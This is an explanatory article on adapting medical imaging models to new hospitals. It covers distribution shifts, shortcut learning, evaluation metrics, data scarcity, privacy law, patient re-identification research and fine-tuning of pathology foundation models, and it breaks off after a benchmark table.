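# Domain adaptation for medical imaging with few cases and restricted data

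## What changes when a model moves to another hospital

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with using a model in a setting unlike the one it was trained in. In medical imaging, the new setting is usually another hospital. A developer trains a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, or to outline tumours on brain scans, with images from one or a few hospitals. Other hospitals that install it have different scanners and patients, and a disease that is common in one place may be rare in another. Retraining on local images would help if hospitals had enough scans labelled by experts, but most have few and cannot freely share images to make up the shortfall.

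In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that reads X-rays holds up at outside hospitals, and they knew of no earlier test of this. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network of care sites. They used the NIH and Mount Sinai images to train a convolutional neural network, a program that detects visual patterns through many layers of small filters, to recognise pneumonia. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

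A second network, trained to identify the hospital instead of the disease, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). Because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, ranking every patient by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So the fall to 0.815 at Indiana started from an inflated figure. The pooled network did no worse there than networks trained on one hospital only, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, though Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are wide.

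The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set the disease rates. They drew 10,000 patients from each training hospital and kept pneumonia at 5% overall, but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. Only the split had changed, so it caused both the apparent improvement on the training hospitals and the drop at Indiana.

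### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical meaning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) include the pneumonia network among their examples and describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. The most visible cue for that network was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because Zech and colleagues divided each film into 49 regions and found that, on average, 35.7 of them could each identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

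Later work found the same signal in other kinds of image. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain MRI scans to 12 × 12 × 12 points and trained a simple classifier to identify the scanning site. It scored 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.33 when identifying the patient's sex from the same images. Foundation models, which are pretrained on large numbers of images for use in many tasks, also retain the signal. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every pathology model it tested encodes the medical centre to a large extent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising that work, reports that the centre could be recovered with 93 to 99% accuracy from nine of ten models. However, the presence of a cue does not prove that a model relies on it, so the experiment with engineered disease rates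 is stronger evidence of reliance than site classifiers are.

Some shortcuts still work when a model moves to another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on the film predicts the diagnosis in any hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. It reports a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from images and report text, although a check of the films showed that some of the drain labels were wrong. As Zech and colleagues pointed out, a network that relies on drains could pass a test at an outside hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient in the emergency room.

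### From a scan to a decision

The way these models learn explains why shortcuts come so easily. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of the same design that Zech and colleagues used, DenseNet-121, on NIH chest X-rays. The network takes a picture of 320 × 320 pixels and turns it into 1,024 numbers, its features. A last layer forms a weighted sum $z$ of these for each of 14 findings and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. During training each picture comes with a label $y$, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not, and the program computes a loss

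$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

The loss is near zero when score and label agree and grows large when the network is confidently wrong. After each small batch of images, the program shifts the network's millions of weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network this way on 76,491 radiographs, giving extra weight to the rarer positive labels. They used another 13,795 to choose the best version and tested it on 21,834 from patients who appeared in neither set. Because the loss depends only on the label and the score, any pattern that predicts the label will lower it, whether the pattern lies in the lung or in the corner of the film.

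Someone must choose the score above which the software flags a case. This threshold, called the operating point, determines how many patients the software misses and how many it flags needlessly. The invented counts below show the results of applying one model, at one threshold, to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A (100 ill) | Hospital B (10 ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives, TP) | 90 | 9 |
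| Ill and missed (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives, FP) | 180 | 198 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 792 |
| Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity, TN / (TN + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP) | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Neither depends on how common the disease is, but positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, depends on it heavily. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates this with an example that keeps sensitivity and specificity the same. A model can therefore have a higher positive predictive value at a hospital where it ranks patients less well. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their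 NIH-trained network to catch 95% of cases at each hospital. Of the flagged patients, 1.5% had pneumonia at NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, yet the AUC, which measures ranking, was higher at NIH (0.750) than at Mount Sinai (0.695).

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so one in five patients who receive a score of 0.2 should have the disease. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Zech and colleagues measured the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, for each pairing of training and test hospital and found values from 0.047 to 10.4.

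Models that draw outlines are usually measured by Dice overlap, which is twice the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas. Counted in pixels, this is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists as the same quantity as the F1 score used for classifiers. If the counts for hospital A were pixels of a tumour, the Dice overlap would be 180/370, or 0.49.

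When a model moves to another hospital, its AUC can hold up while its sensitivity at a fixed threshold drops sharply. In the 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues took the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores on NIH images and applied them unchanged at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, over the eight findings labelled at both sites. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, over the ten findings they could compare, probably because radiologists had agreed the Hanoi labels by consensus while NIH's came from automatic reading of reports. The thresholds transferred much less well. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), sensitivity dropped from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where the model found one case out of 121. It still ranked oedema cases fairly well there, with an AUC of 0.83, but nearly all their scores were below the threshold,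 so the model would have looked fit for use on AUC alone.

### Domains and the five kinds of shift

A domain is a setting, such as one hospital, scanner or patient population, whose images share a statistical distribution. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) define it formally in *Domain Generalization* as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. The source domain supplies the training data, the target domain is where the model will be used, and domain shift is any difference between them. A domain can be smaller than a hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency-department films without error. The two departments' portable X-ray machines came from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%).

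Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort domain shifts by asking how the data came about. Let $Z$ be the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A scanner turns it into the image $X$. The label $Y$ can enter in two ways. If a radiologist outlines a tumour on the scan, the image comes first and the label follows from it, so that

$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z)\,P(X\mid Z)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

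If a biopsy settles the diagnosis, the disease comes first. It shapes the anatomy, and the anatomy shapes the image:

$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y)\,P(Z\mid Y)\,P(X\mid Z).$$

It helps to ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Each formula has three factors, and any of them can differ between source and target. Both formulas include $P(X\mid Z)$, so there are five kinds of shift.

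Population shift is a change in $P(Z)$, the distribution of patient characteristics such as age, sex, habits or ancestry. For example, Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and NIH's were 47. In principle, a model remains accurate after such a shift if its training data included enough patients of every kind it will be used on. Its accuracy is not guaranteed for kinds of patients missing from that data.

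Acquisition shift is a change in $P(X\mid Z)$, or how a given body becomes an image. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on scans from a 3-tesla research MRI machine and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The shift is easiest to isolate in pathology, where a laboratory can digitise the same glass slide on several devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of this kind in which AUC stayed largely stable but calibration changed with the scanner.

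Annotation shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so that the same image would receive a different label. At Mount Sinai, the software that extracted labels from reports counted a film as positive when the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at NIH or Indiana. Calculation can't correct this, so somebody has to reconcile the labelling rules or relabel at least some of the images.

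Prevalence shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the share of patients who have the disease, such as the 34.2% at Mount Sinai against 1.0% at Indiana. It is the easiest to correct when it comes alone. If each disease looks the same in both places, Bayes' rule turns a calibrated source probability into a target probability:

$$P_T(y\mid x) = \frac{w_y\,P_S(y\mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\,P_S(k\mid x)}, \qquad w_y = \frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}.$$

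A score of 0.50 at Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia would become about 0.02 at Indiana's. With two classes, the formula preserves the order of the scores, so AUC stays the same, but calibration and the sensible threshold change.

Manifestation shift is a change in $P(Z\mid Y)$, or how a disease appears in the body. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Pneumonia was plausibly more advanced in the Mount Sinai patients, though Zech and colleagues did not measure severity. Like annotation shift, manifestation shift is hard to correct without strong assumptions about how the disease differs between hospitals.

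A real move to another hospital combines several of these changes. The hospitals in the pneumonia study differed in patients, disease rates, equipment and labelling rules, and probably in severity too, so apart from the engineered experiment nobody can say how much each contributed. The mixture matters because each remedy addresses only certain changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence can badly damage calibration when the true cause is a new scanner, and that image harmonisation, which makes scans from different machines look alike, does nothing about prevalence. A new scanner and a new disease rate can change a model's scores in similar ways, so it may be impossible to tell from the scores alone which has happened. Terminology also varies. Roschewitz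 and colleagues group acquisition and population shift together as "covariate shift", a common term in the literature.

### Which data each remedy needs

A hospital's options for handling a shift depend first on the data it has. Transfer learning is the broadest term and covers any reuse of what a model learned on one dataset or task for another. Domain adaptation is the type of transfer learning in which the task stays the same but the distribution of the data changes (*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, 2022).

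Fine-tuning, the most common form of transfer learning, continues training an existing model on a smaller set of labelled images. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) took a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays of adults and fine-tuned it on 4,172 of children. Fine-tuning needs only the trained model and the new labelled images. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs the original (source) images but no labels for the new (target) images. In the notation of *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), fine-tuning minimises a loss $L(x_t, y_t)$ on target images and their labels, while domain adaptation minimises $L(x_s, y_s) + L(x_s, x_t)$. The first term keeps the model accurate on labelled source images, and the second compares source and target images without using labels for either.

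| Method | Source images | Target images | Target labels | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No, only the trained model | Yes | Yes | Before use |
| Supervised domain adaptation | Yes, with labels | Yes | Yes, often few | Before use |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes, with labels | Yes | No | Before use |
| Source-free adaptation | No, only the trained model | Yes | No | Before use |
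| Test-time adaptation | No, only the trained model | Yes, as they arrive | No | During use |
| Domain generalisation | Yes, with labels, best from several domains | No | No | Never after the original training |

Source-free and test-time adaptation differ mainly in timing. In source-free adaptation, a hospital collects a set of its own scans and adapts the model to them before using it to read patients' images. In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts online, using the same unlabelled images it is reading (*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, 2024). These terms, too, are used loosely. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what hospitals can share with one another, and puts adaptation without source data under "unsupervised fine-tuning". It treats federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together by exchanging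 model updates instead of images, as a separate category.

Domain generalisation uses no data from the target domain. The developer trains a model on several source domains, hoping that whatever works across all of them will also work in a new one. The idea began with the automatic sorting of cells in blood samples, where each new patient is in effect a new domain and nobody can collect that patient's data in advance. Zhou and colleagues cite the finding that purpose-built methods often do no better than ordinary training on the pooled data when researchers use larger networks and tune both approaches with equal care.

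The table lists what each method needs to run. Whichever method a hospital chooses, it also needs some labelled target images to check whether the method helped.

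## Why clinical image collections are small and hard to share

A large hospital stores far more scans than any adaptation method needs, but it lacks reliably labeled scans of the right disease and permission to share them.

### How few cases a hospital has

The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects at most 5 people in 10,000. A hospital that serves 500,000 people therefore has no more than 250 patients with any one rare disease, and about five if the disease affects one person in 100,000. Studies of uncommon conditions are scarce for the same reason. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, a review of programs that outline the heart in people born with heart defects, found only 14 studies, with between 20 and 3,750 participants each.

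A disease can also be common in one region and almost absent from image collections worldwide. Many former gold miners in Southern Africa have silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Case for Local AI Development* that they had about 2,000 chest X-rays of miners exposed to the dust but found no international dataset with silicosis cases.

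Screening programmes have the opposite problem. They examine huge numbers of people, nearly all of them healthy. If a share $\pi$ of those examined has the disease, collecting $n$ cases takes about

$$N = \frac{n}{\pi}$$

examinations. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), breast screening in England found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25, so 100 cancers take about 11,100 examinations. The rate was lower in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 5.7 per 1,000 where radiologists worked without AI, which makes about 17,500 examinations per 100 cancers.

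These totals assume that all the cases can be pooled, but a hospital with several scanners needs cases from each. Collecting 100 cancers from a machine that handles a share $s$ of the examinations takes $100/(\pi s)$ examinations across the hospital. At the English rate, that is about 44,400 for a machine that handles a quarter of the work. If 100 cancers are instead spread evenly over four machines, each machine has 25, and one missed case changes that machine's measured sensitivity by four percentage points.

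A hospital can save storage and labelling time by keeping every examination that shows cancer and only a sample of the healthy ones. It still has to wait until it has examined enough women to find the cancers it needs. The collection also no longer reflects the real disease rate, so any probabilities learned from it must be corrected for prevalence.

### What a reliable label costs

Outlining organs or tumours is the slowest kind of labelling. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AbdomenAtlas-8K* that an annotator needs 30 to 60 minutes to outline one organ on one abdominal CT scan. At an hour per organ, outlining eight organs on 200 scans would take one person 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. The team avoided most of this work by having models draft the outlines and annotators check the parts most likely to be wrong. They finished 8,448 scans in three weeks, compared with an estimated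 30.8 years by hand.

Having experts correct AI-drafted labels is now common. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026), in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, reviewed 45 public collections and found that experts had labelled 60% of them by hand and had corrected AI drafts in another 35%. The saving may be smaller at a hospital whose scans differ from those the drafting model was trained on. The drafts will be worst on the images the hospital wants to adapt to, and a tired reviewer who accepts too many drafts will copy the model's mistakes into the new labels.

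When a label is a simple yes or no, the radiologist's report already contains it. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, examined 535 deep-learning studies published from 2015 to 2019. In 66% of them the label came from the radiology report, and in only 9% from pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue. Labels from reports cost little, but a model trained on them also learns the radiologists' errors.

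Better confirmation of a diagnosis often arrives late. A mammogram read as clear is confirmed only if no cancer appears before the next screening round, about three years later in England. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* covers 194,145 UK examinations. Screening found 1,718 cancers, and another 293 appeared between rounds. A hospital that took its labels from the screening result would have mislabelled those 293, about 15% of all the cancers, as clear. An AI system had marked 93 of the 293 mammograms as suspicious, and the hospital would have counted all 93 as false alarms.

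*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography system on 115,973 examinations, used 39 months of follow-up to label them. A hospital that installs a new mammography machine would wait about as long for labels of that quality, and the manufacturer may well have updated the machine's software by then.

### How large the collections are and where they come from

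The median study in the review by Kelly and colleagues had 460 patients, and 44% of the studies took their data from a single hospital. Those studies are old, but newer reviews of single specialties give similar numbers. The median was 174 patients in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Wireless Capsule Endoscopy*, which covers cameras that patients swallow, and about 530 in the training data that *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence* surveyed. *Publicly Available Datasets for Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery* reports a median of 100 patients, though a few large collections raise the mean to 756.

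Half the studies in *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks*, a review of X-ray, MRI and ultrasound work, used between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. But several images of one patient, or thousands of video frames from one swallowed camera, give a model much less information about how people differ than the same number of images from different patients.

Public collections are generally no larger. In *Project Imaging-X*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open datasets and found that most held only thousands of images. They attribute this to the cost of equipment and expert labelling, and to ethical and privacy limits. Among the 45 abdominal CT collections that Danaei and colleagues list, the median number of public scans is 159, 17 collections have fewer than 100, and 24 come from a single centre.

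Researchers have responded by merging datasets, but duplicate scans make the gain smaller than the totals suggest. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 1,034 public datasets with 564,885 three-dimensional scans and found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the copies they could identify left 524,250 scans, a loss of 7.2%. This is a lower limit, because they also checked 4,000 pairs that their software had not flagged and found 974 duplicates, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of one scan. Duplication is much worse in abdominal CT, where only 23,746 of the 47,049 scans that Danaei and colleagues counted were original.

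Duplicate scans do the most damage when a model is tested. External validation means testing on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data, and a developer can easily assume that two datasets with different names meet that condition. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that FLARE23 and DAP Atlas both contain scans from a third dataset, AutoPET. If a model were trained on FLARE23 and tested on DAP Atlas, some of the test patients would also be in its training data.

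The United States supplies more public data than any other country, usually followed by China. The United States accounts for 21% of the abdominal CT datasets, and China and France for 9% each. About three-quarters come from North America and Europe, and most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East contribute nothing. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in clinical AI papers from 2019, with 40.8% of databases from the United States and 13.7% from China.

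Commercial eye software is validated on data from a somewhat wider range of countries. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* counted 192 datasets used to validate such products. Of these, 39 came from the United States, 27 from China and 15 each from Britain and India, and a quarter came from low- and middle-income countries. By contrast, *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries. A West African hospital looking for public scans similar to its own patients' will therefore often find none.

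### What the law asks before images can move

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) lets hospitals share images without asking patients once they have de-identified the images by one of two methods. Under the "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more exact than the year, device serial numbers and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". It must also have no knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under "expert determination", a qualified person certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

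Deleting dates and device numbers makes domain adaptation harder, because these details show which scanner made an image and when its settings changed. A hospital that needs to keep the dates can share a "limited data set" for research under an agreement that forbids the recipient to identify patients. To share fully identifiable images, it needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board.

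The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is stricter. It prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. Member states may add their own conditions for health data, so a project with hospitals in three countries may have to satisfy three sets of rules. The regulation still covers images whose patient names have been replaced with codes, as long as the hospital keeps the key. It exempts only anonymous data, meaning data that nobody can trace to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

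In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this a little. It ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people they describe. When a hospital sends out coded scans, much therefore depends on whether the recipient could recognise a patient from the scan itself.

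The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, is meant to make health data easier to reuse. Hospitals will have to make the data they hold available for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms. National bodies will issue permits, and patients will be able to opt out. Permit holders will work on the data in a secure computing environment and take out only results that contain no personal data.

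The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on reuse apply only from March 2029 for most data, including hospital records, and from 2031 for some types, such as genetic data. As of late 2026, it therefore gives developers no right to images. Finland already runs a permit office of this kind, Findata, under its own law. Even after 2029, a method that compares two hospitals' images side by side will need both sets in the same secure environment, and a trained model may leave that environment only if it does not reveal details of the patients in its training data.

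Legal permission to share scans is rarely enough. An ethics committee usually has to approve the study, sometimes at every site, and patients who agreed to one use of their scans may not have agreed to another. The hospitals then negotiate contracts covering permitted uses, storage, liability and publication. If ten hospitals each sign with every other, they need 45 agreements. A central coordinator cuts that to ten, but all ten hospitals must trust the coordinator.

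Images are also worth money. In 2018 ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had given Paige.AI, a start-up in which some hospital insiders held stakes, exclusive use of its archive of 25 million tissue slides. Two well-known pathology foundation models, UNI and Prov-GigaPath, were trained on more than 100,000 and 171,000 slides respectively, and Tang and colleagues describe both collections as private. A hospital may be allowed to use such a model but have no access to its training images.

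### Why removing names is not enough

An MRI scan of the head includes the skin, so software can reconstruct the patient's face from it. To test the privacy risk, Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers who had already had a head MRI, reconstructed a face from each scan, and used commercial face-recognition software to match the photographs to the reconstructions. The software ranked the right scan first for 70 of the 84 people (83%) and in its top five for 80 (95%).

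In a follow-up, *Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (2021), Schwarz and colleagues matched 97% of scans from 157 volunteers. These tests were easier than a real attack in one respect, because the software chose among at most 157 people, all known to be in the set. Searching tens of thousands of scans would produce more false matches, although someone who knew the patient's age, sex and hospital could shorten the list considerably.

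The usual defence is defacing, in which software removes or blurs the face before the hospital releases the scan. In the 2021 study, the face-recognition software still matched 28 to 38% of scans treated with popular defacing programs. Defacing also altered the brain measurements that standard research software produced. Schwarz and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the patient's face with an average one. It disturbed the measurements less in most comparisons, but the advantage was modest, and it protected patients only about as well as the best existing program.

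Defacing makes some scans useless, such as those of tumours in the sinuses or eye socket, because it removes the region where the tumour lies. It can also create a domain shift, since a model trained on defaced research scans will be used on scans of whole heads in the clinic.

Chest X-rays can also identify people, even though they show no face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, trained a network to score how likely two films were to show the same person, using the public NIH collection of 112,120 films from 30,805 unnamed patients. The network reached an AUC of 0.994 and still recognised patients whose films were taken ten or more years apart. When it searched the test images for another film of a given patient, its top match was correct 99.6% of the time. On collections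 from other institutions, the best figure for this search was 94.4%.

The network links films from the same patient without identifying the patient by name. To learn the name, an attacker would need one film already labelled with it, perhaps from a lost disc or a careless email. The attacker could then use that film to find the patient's other films in a public collection and read the attached diagnoses. These films have no equivalent of defacing, because the identifying pattern lies in the anatomy that doctors need to see.

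Copies of a single scan are easier still to link. To find duplicates, Kirchhoff and colleagues shrank each scan to 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded only whether each point was brighter or darker than the median, giving a fingerprint of 4,096 ones and zeros. Of 1,000 pairs whose fingerprints differed in fewer than 100 places, 989 were true duplicates. The method needs no patient details, so anyone with two releases of a scan could combine the age given in one with the diagnosis given in the other. Datasets rarely share stable identifiers, which protects patients but also makes it hard for developers to notice when their training and test sets overlap.

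### Four situations

A hospital's options for using a model from elsewhere depend mostly on whether it has labels for its own images and whether images can be moved in or out. Getting labels depends on expert time and on how long confirmation takes. A hospital that may not send its scans out can often still receive public ones. Together, these two factors lead to four situations.

| Situation | How a hospital gets there | What it can try |
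|---|---|---|
| A few labels | Experts can spare some weeks, or some cases already have a confirmed diagnosis | Fine-tuning |
| Only unlabelled images | The archive is full, but nobody has time to label it or confirmation is years away; the source images are public or available under contract | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
| No source images | The developer may not or will not release the training images and supplies only the model | Source-free or test-time adaptation |
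| No exchange of images at all | Several hospitals each have too few labelled cases, and none may send them out | Federated learning |

A hospital can be in more than one of these situations at once, such as having few labels and no source images. Federated learning is most attractive for rare diseases, where no single hospital will ever have enough cases. However, the updates that hospitals exchange can leak information about patients.

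A hospital also gets more labels over time. The one with the new mammography machine has only unlabelled images from it in the first weeks. After some months it has biopsy results for the cancers that screening found, and after about three years it knows which of the clear results were wrong. If it adapts the model at the start, it has only the unlabelled images to work with, but it can use the later labels to check whether the change helped.

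## Starting from a model trained on other images

A hospital with 200 labelled scans has far too few to train a large network from scratch. It can instead start with a network already trained on many other images and use its own labels only to adapt that network. The earlier training is called pretraining.

A network processes an image in layers, each working on the output of the layer before it. Early layers respond to edges, spots and colours, which occur in almost any picture. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a gland in a tissue sample, and the last layers are specific to the training task. A pretrained network can already detect the simple features, so the hospital doesn't have to use its own labelled images to train for them. How many of the later layers remain useful depends on how much the new images resemble the old ones. Retraining the last few layers is usually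 enough for everyday photographs, but according to *An overview of deep learning in medical imaging* (2022), medical images need more of the layers retrained.

### How many numbers a hospital has to fit

UNI, a pathology foundation model from 2024, has 303 million weights, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. It processes a tissue slide as thousands of small square tiles and turns each tile into 1,024 features. A hospital might use these features to determine whether a tile contains tumour.

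The approach that needs the least computation is to freeze UNI's weights and train only a last layer on top. As in the chest X-ray network described earlier, this layer turns a weighted sum of the features, $z = w \cdot f + b$, into a probability. The hospital fits 1,025 numbers, the 1,024 weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Full fine-tuning also changes all 303 million of UNI's weights.

Adapters lie in between. An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer inserts into a frozen network. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

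$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 1,024 rows and 32 columns, and $A$ has 32 rows and 1,024 columns, so training fits 65,536 numbers, about 6% as many. Developers usually leave some parts of the network without adapters. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, rank-32 adapters amounted to 2.7 to 4.4% of the weights of seven pathology models. The same share of UNI would be 8 to 13 million weights.

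| Approach | What changes | Numbers fitted for UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a linear classifier | Only the new last layer | 1,025 |
| Adapters | The last layer and the inserted matrices | About 8 to 13 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | About 303 million |

Hospitals often have one label for a whole slide, such as the patient's diagnosis, and none for the tiles. Developers then add a small attention network, typically with fewer than a million parameters, that learns how much weight to give each tile when combining them into one score.

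A hospital generally needs fewer labels when it fits fewer parameters, but the relation is loose. The median study in the review by Kelly and colleagues had 460 patients, so with one image per patient even the linear classifier would have more weights than cases. Such a classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Developers prevent this by penalising large weights or stopping the training early, but these methods can't prevent the classifier from using a shortcut if the features contain one that predicts the label.

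### What pretraining on photographs was worth

For years the standard starting point was a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. *An overview of deep learning in medical imaging* describes early work by Shin and colleagues, who found that ImageNet pretraining helped networks find enlarged lymph nodes and classify lung disease on CT, even though CT scans look very different from photographs.

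Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested ImageNet pretraining on two large medical imaging tasks and found little benefit. Small, simple networks did about as well as the standard ImageNet designs. Some of the differences that pretraining did make arose because the standard networks were larger than needed, and had little to do with reusing learned features. The numerical scale of pretrained weights also makes later training easier, whatever the features depict. Both tasks had plenty of data, so the result is weaker evidence for a hospital with 200 scans.

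Photographs differ from scans, which is one likely reason for the disappointing results. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) notes that ImageNet pretraining had worked on colour medical images but that its features suit grey-scale ones poorly. That suggests pretraining on medical images instead, but the network's design matters too. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared an ImageNet network with 13 models pretrained on tissue images, on tasks such as predicting hormone-receptor status in breast cancer. The ImageNet network had clearly lower AUC than the large recent models, and so did RetCCL, which was pretrained on tissue images but has the same older design.

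### Foundation models and the number of labels

Pathology foundation models learn without labels, through self-supervised learning. In the most common form, a program makes two altered copies of a tile, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar features. Because no pathologist has to label the tiles, developers can use whole archives. Virchow2, one of the largest models, was trained on 3.1 million slides.

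A hospital should then need far fewer labelled examples for each new task, according to the review *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labelled cases, would show how many fewer. The benchmark THUNDER, which covers 16 sets of tissue tiles, approximates the two ends of such a curve. Its few-shot test averages the features of a handful of labelled tiles per class and assigns each new tile to the class with the nearest average. Its linear probe trains a classifier like the one above on the full training sets. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Scores are out of 100.

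| Model | Few labels | All labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 79.8 | 86.3 | 6.5 |
| Virchow2 | 73.9 | 84.8 | 10.9 |
| Midnight-12k | 71.5 | 84.4 | 12.9 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 7.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 7.5 |
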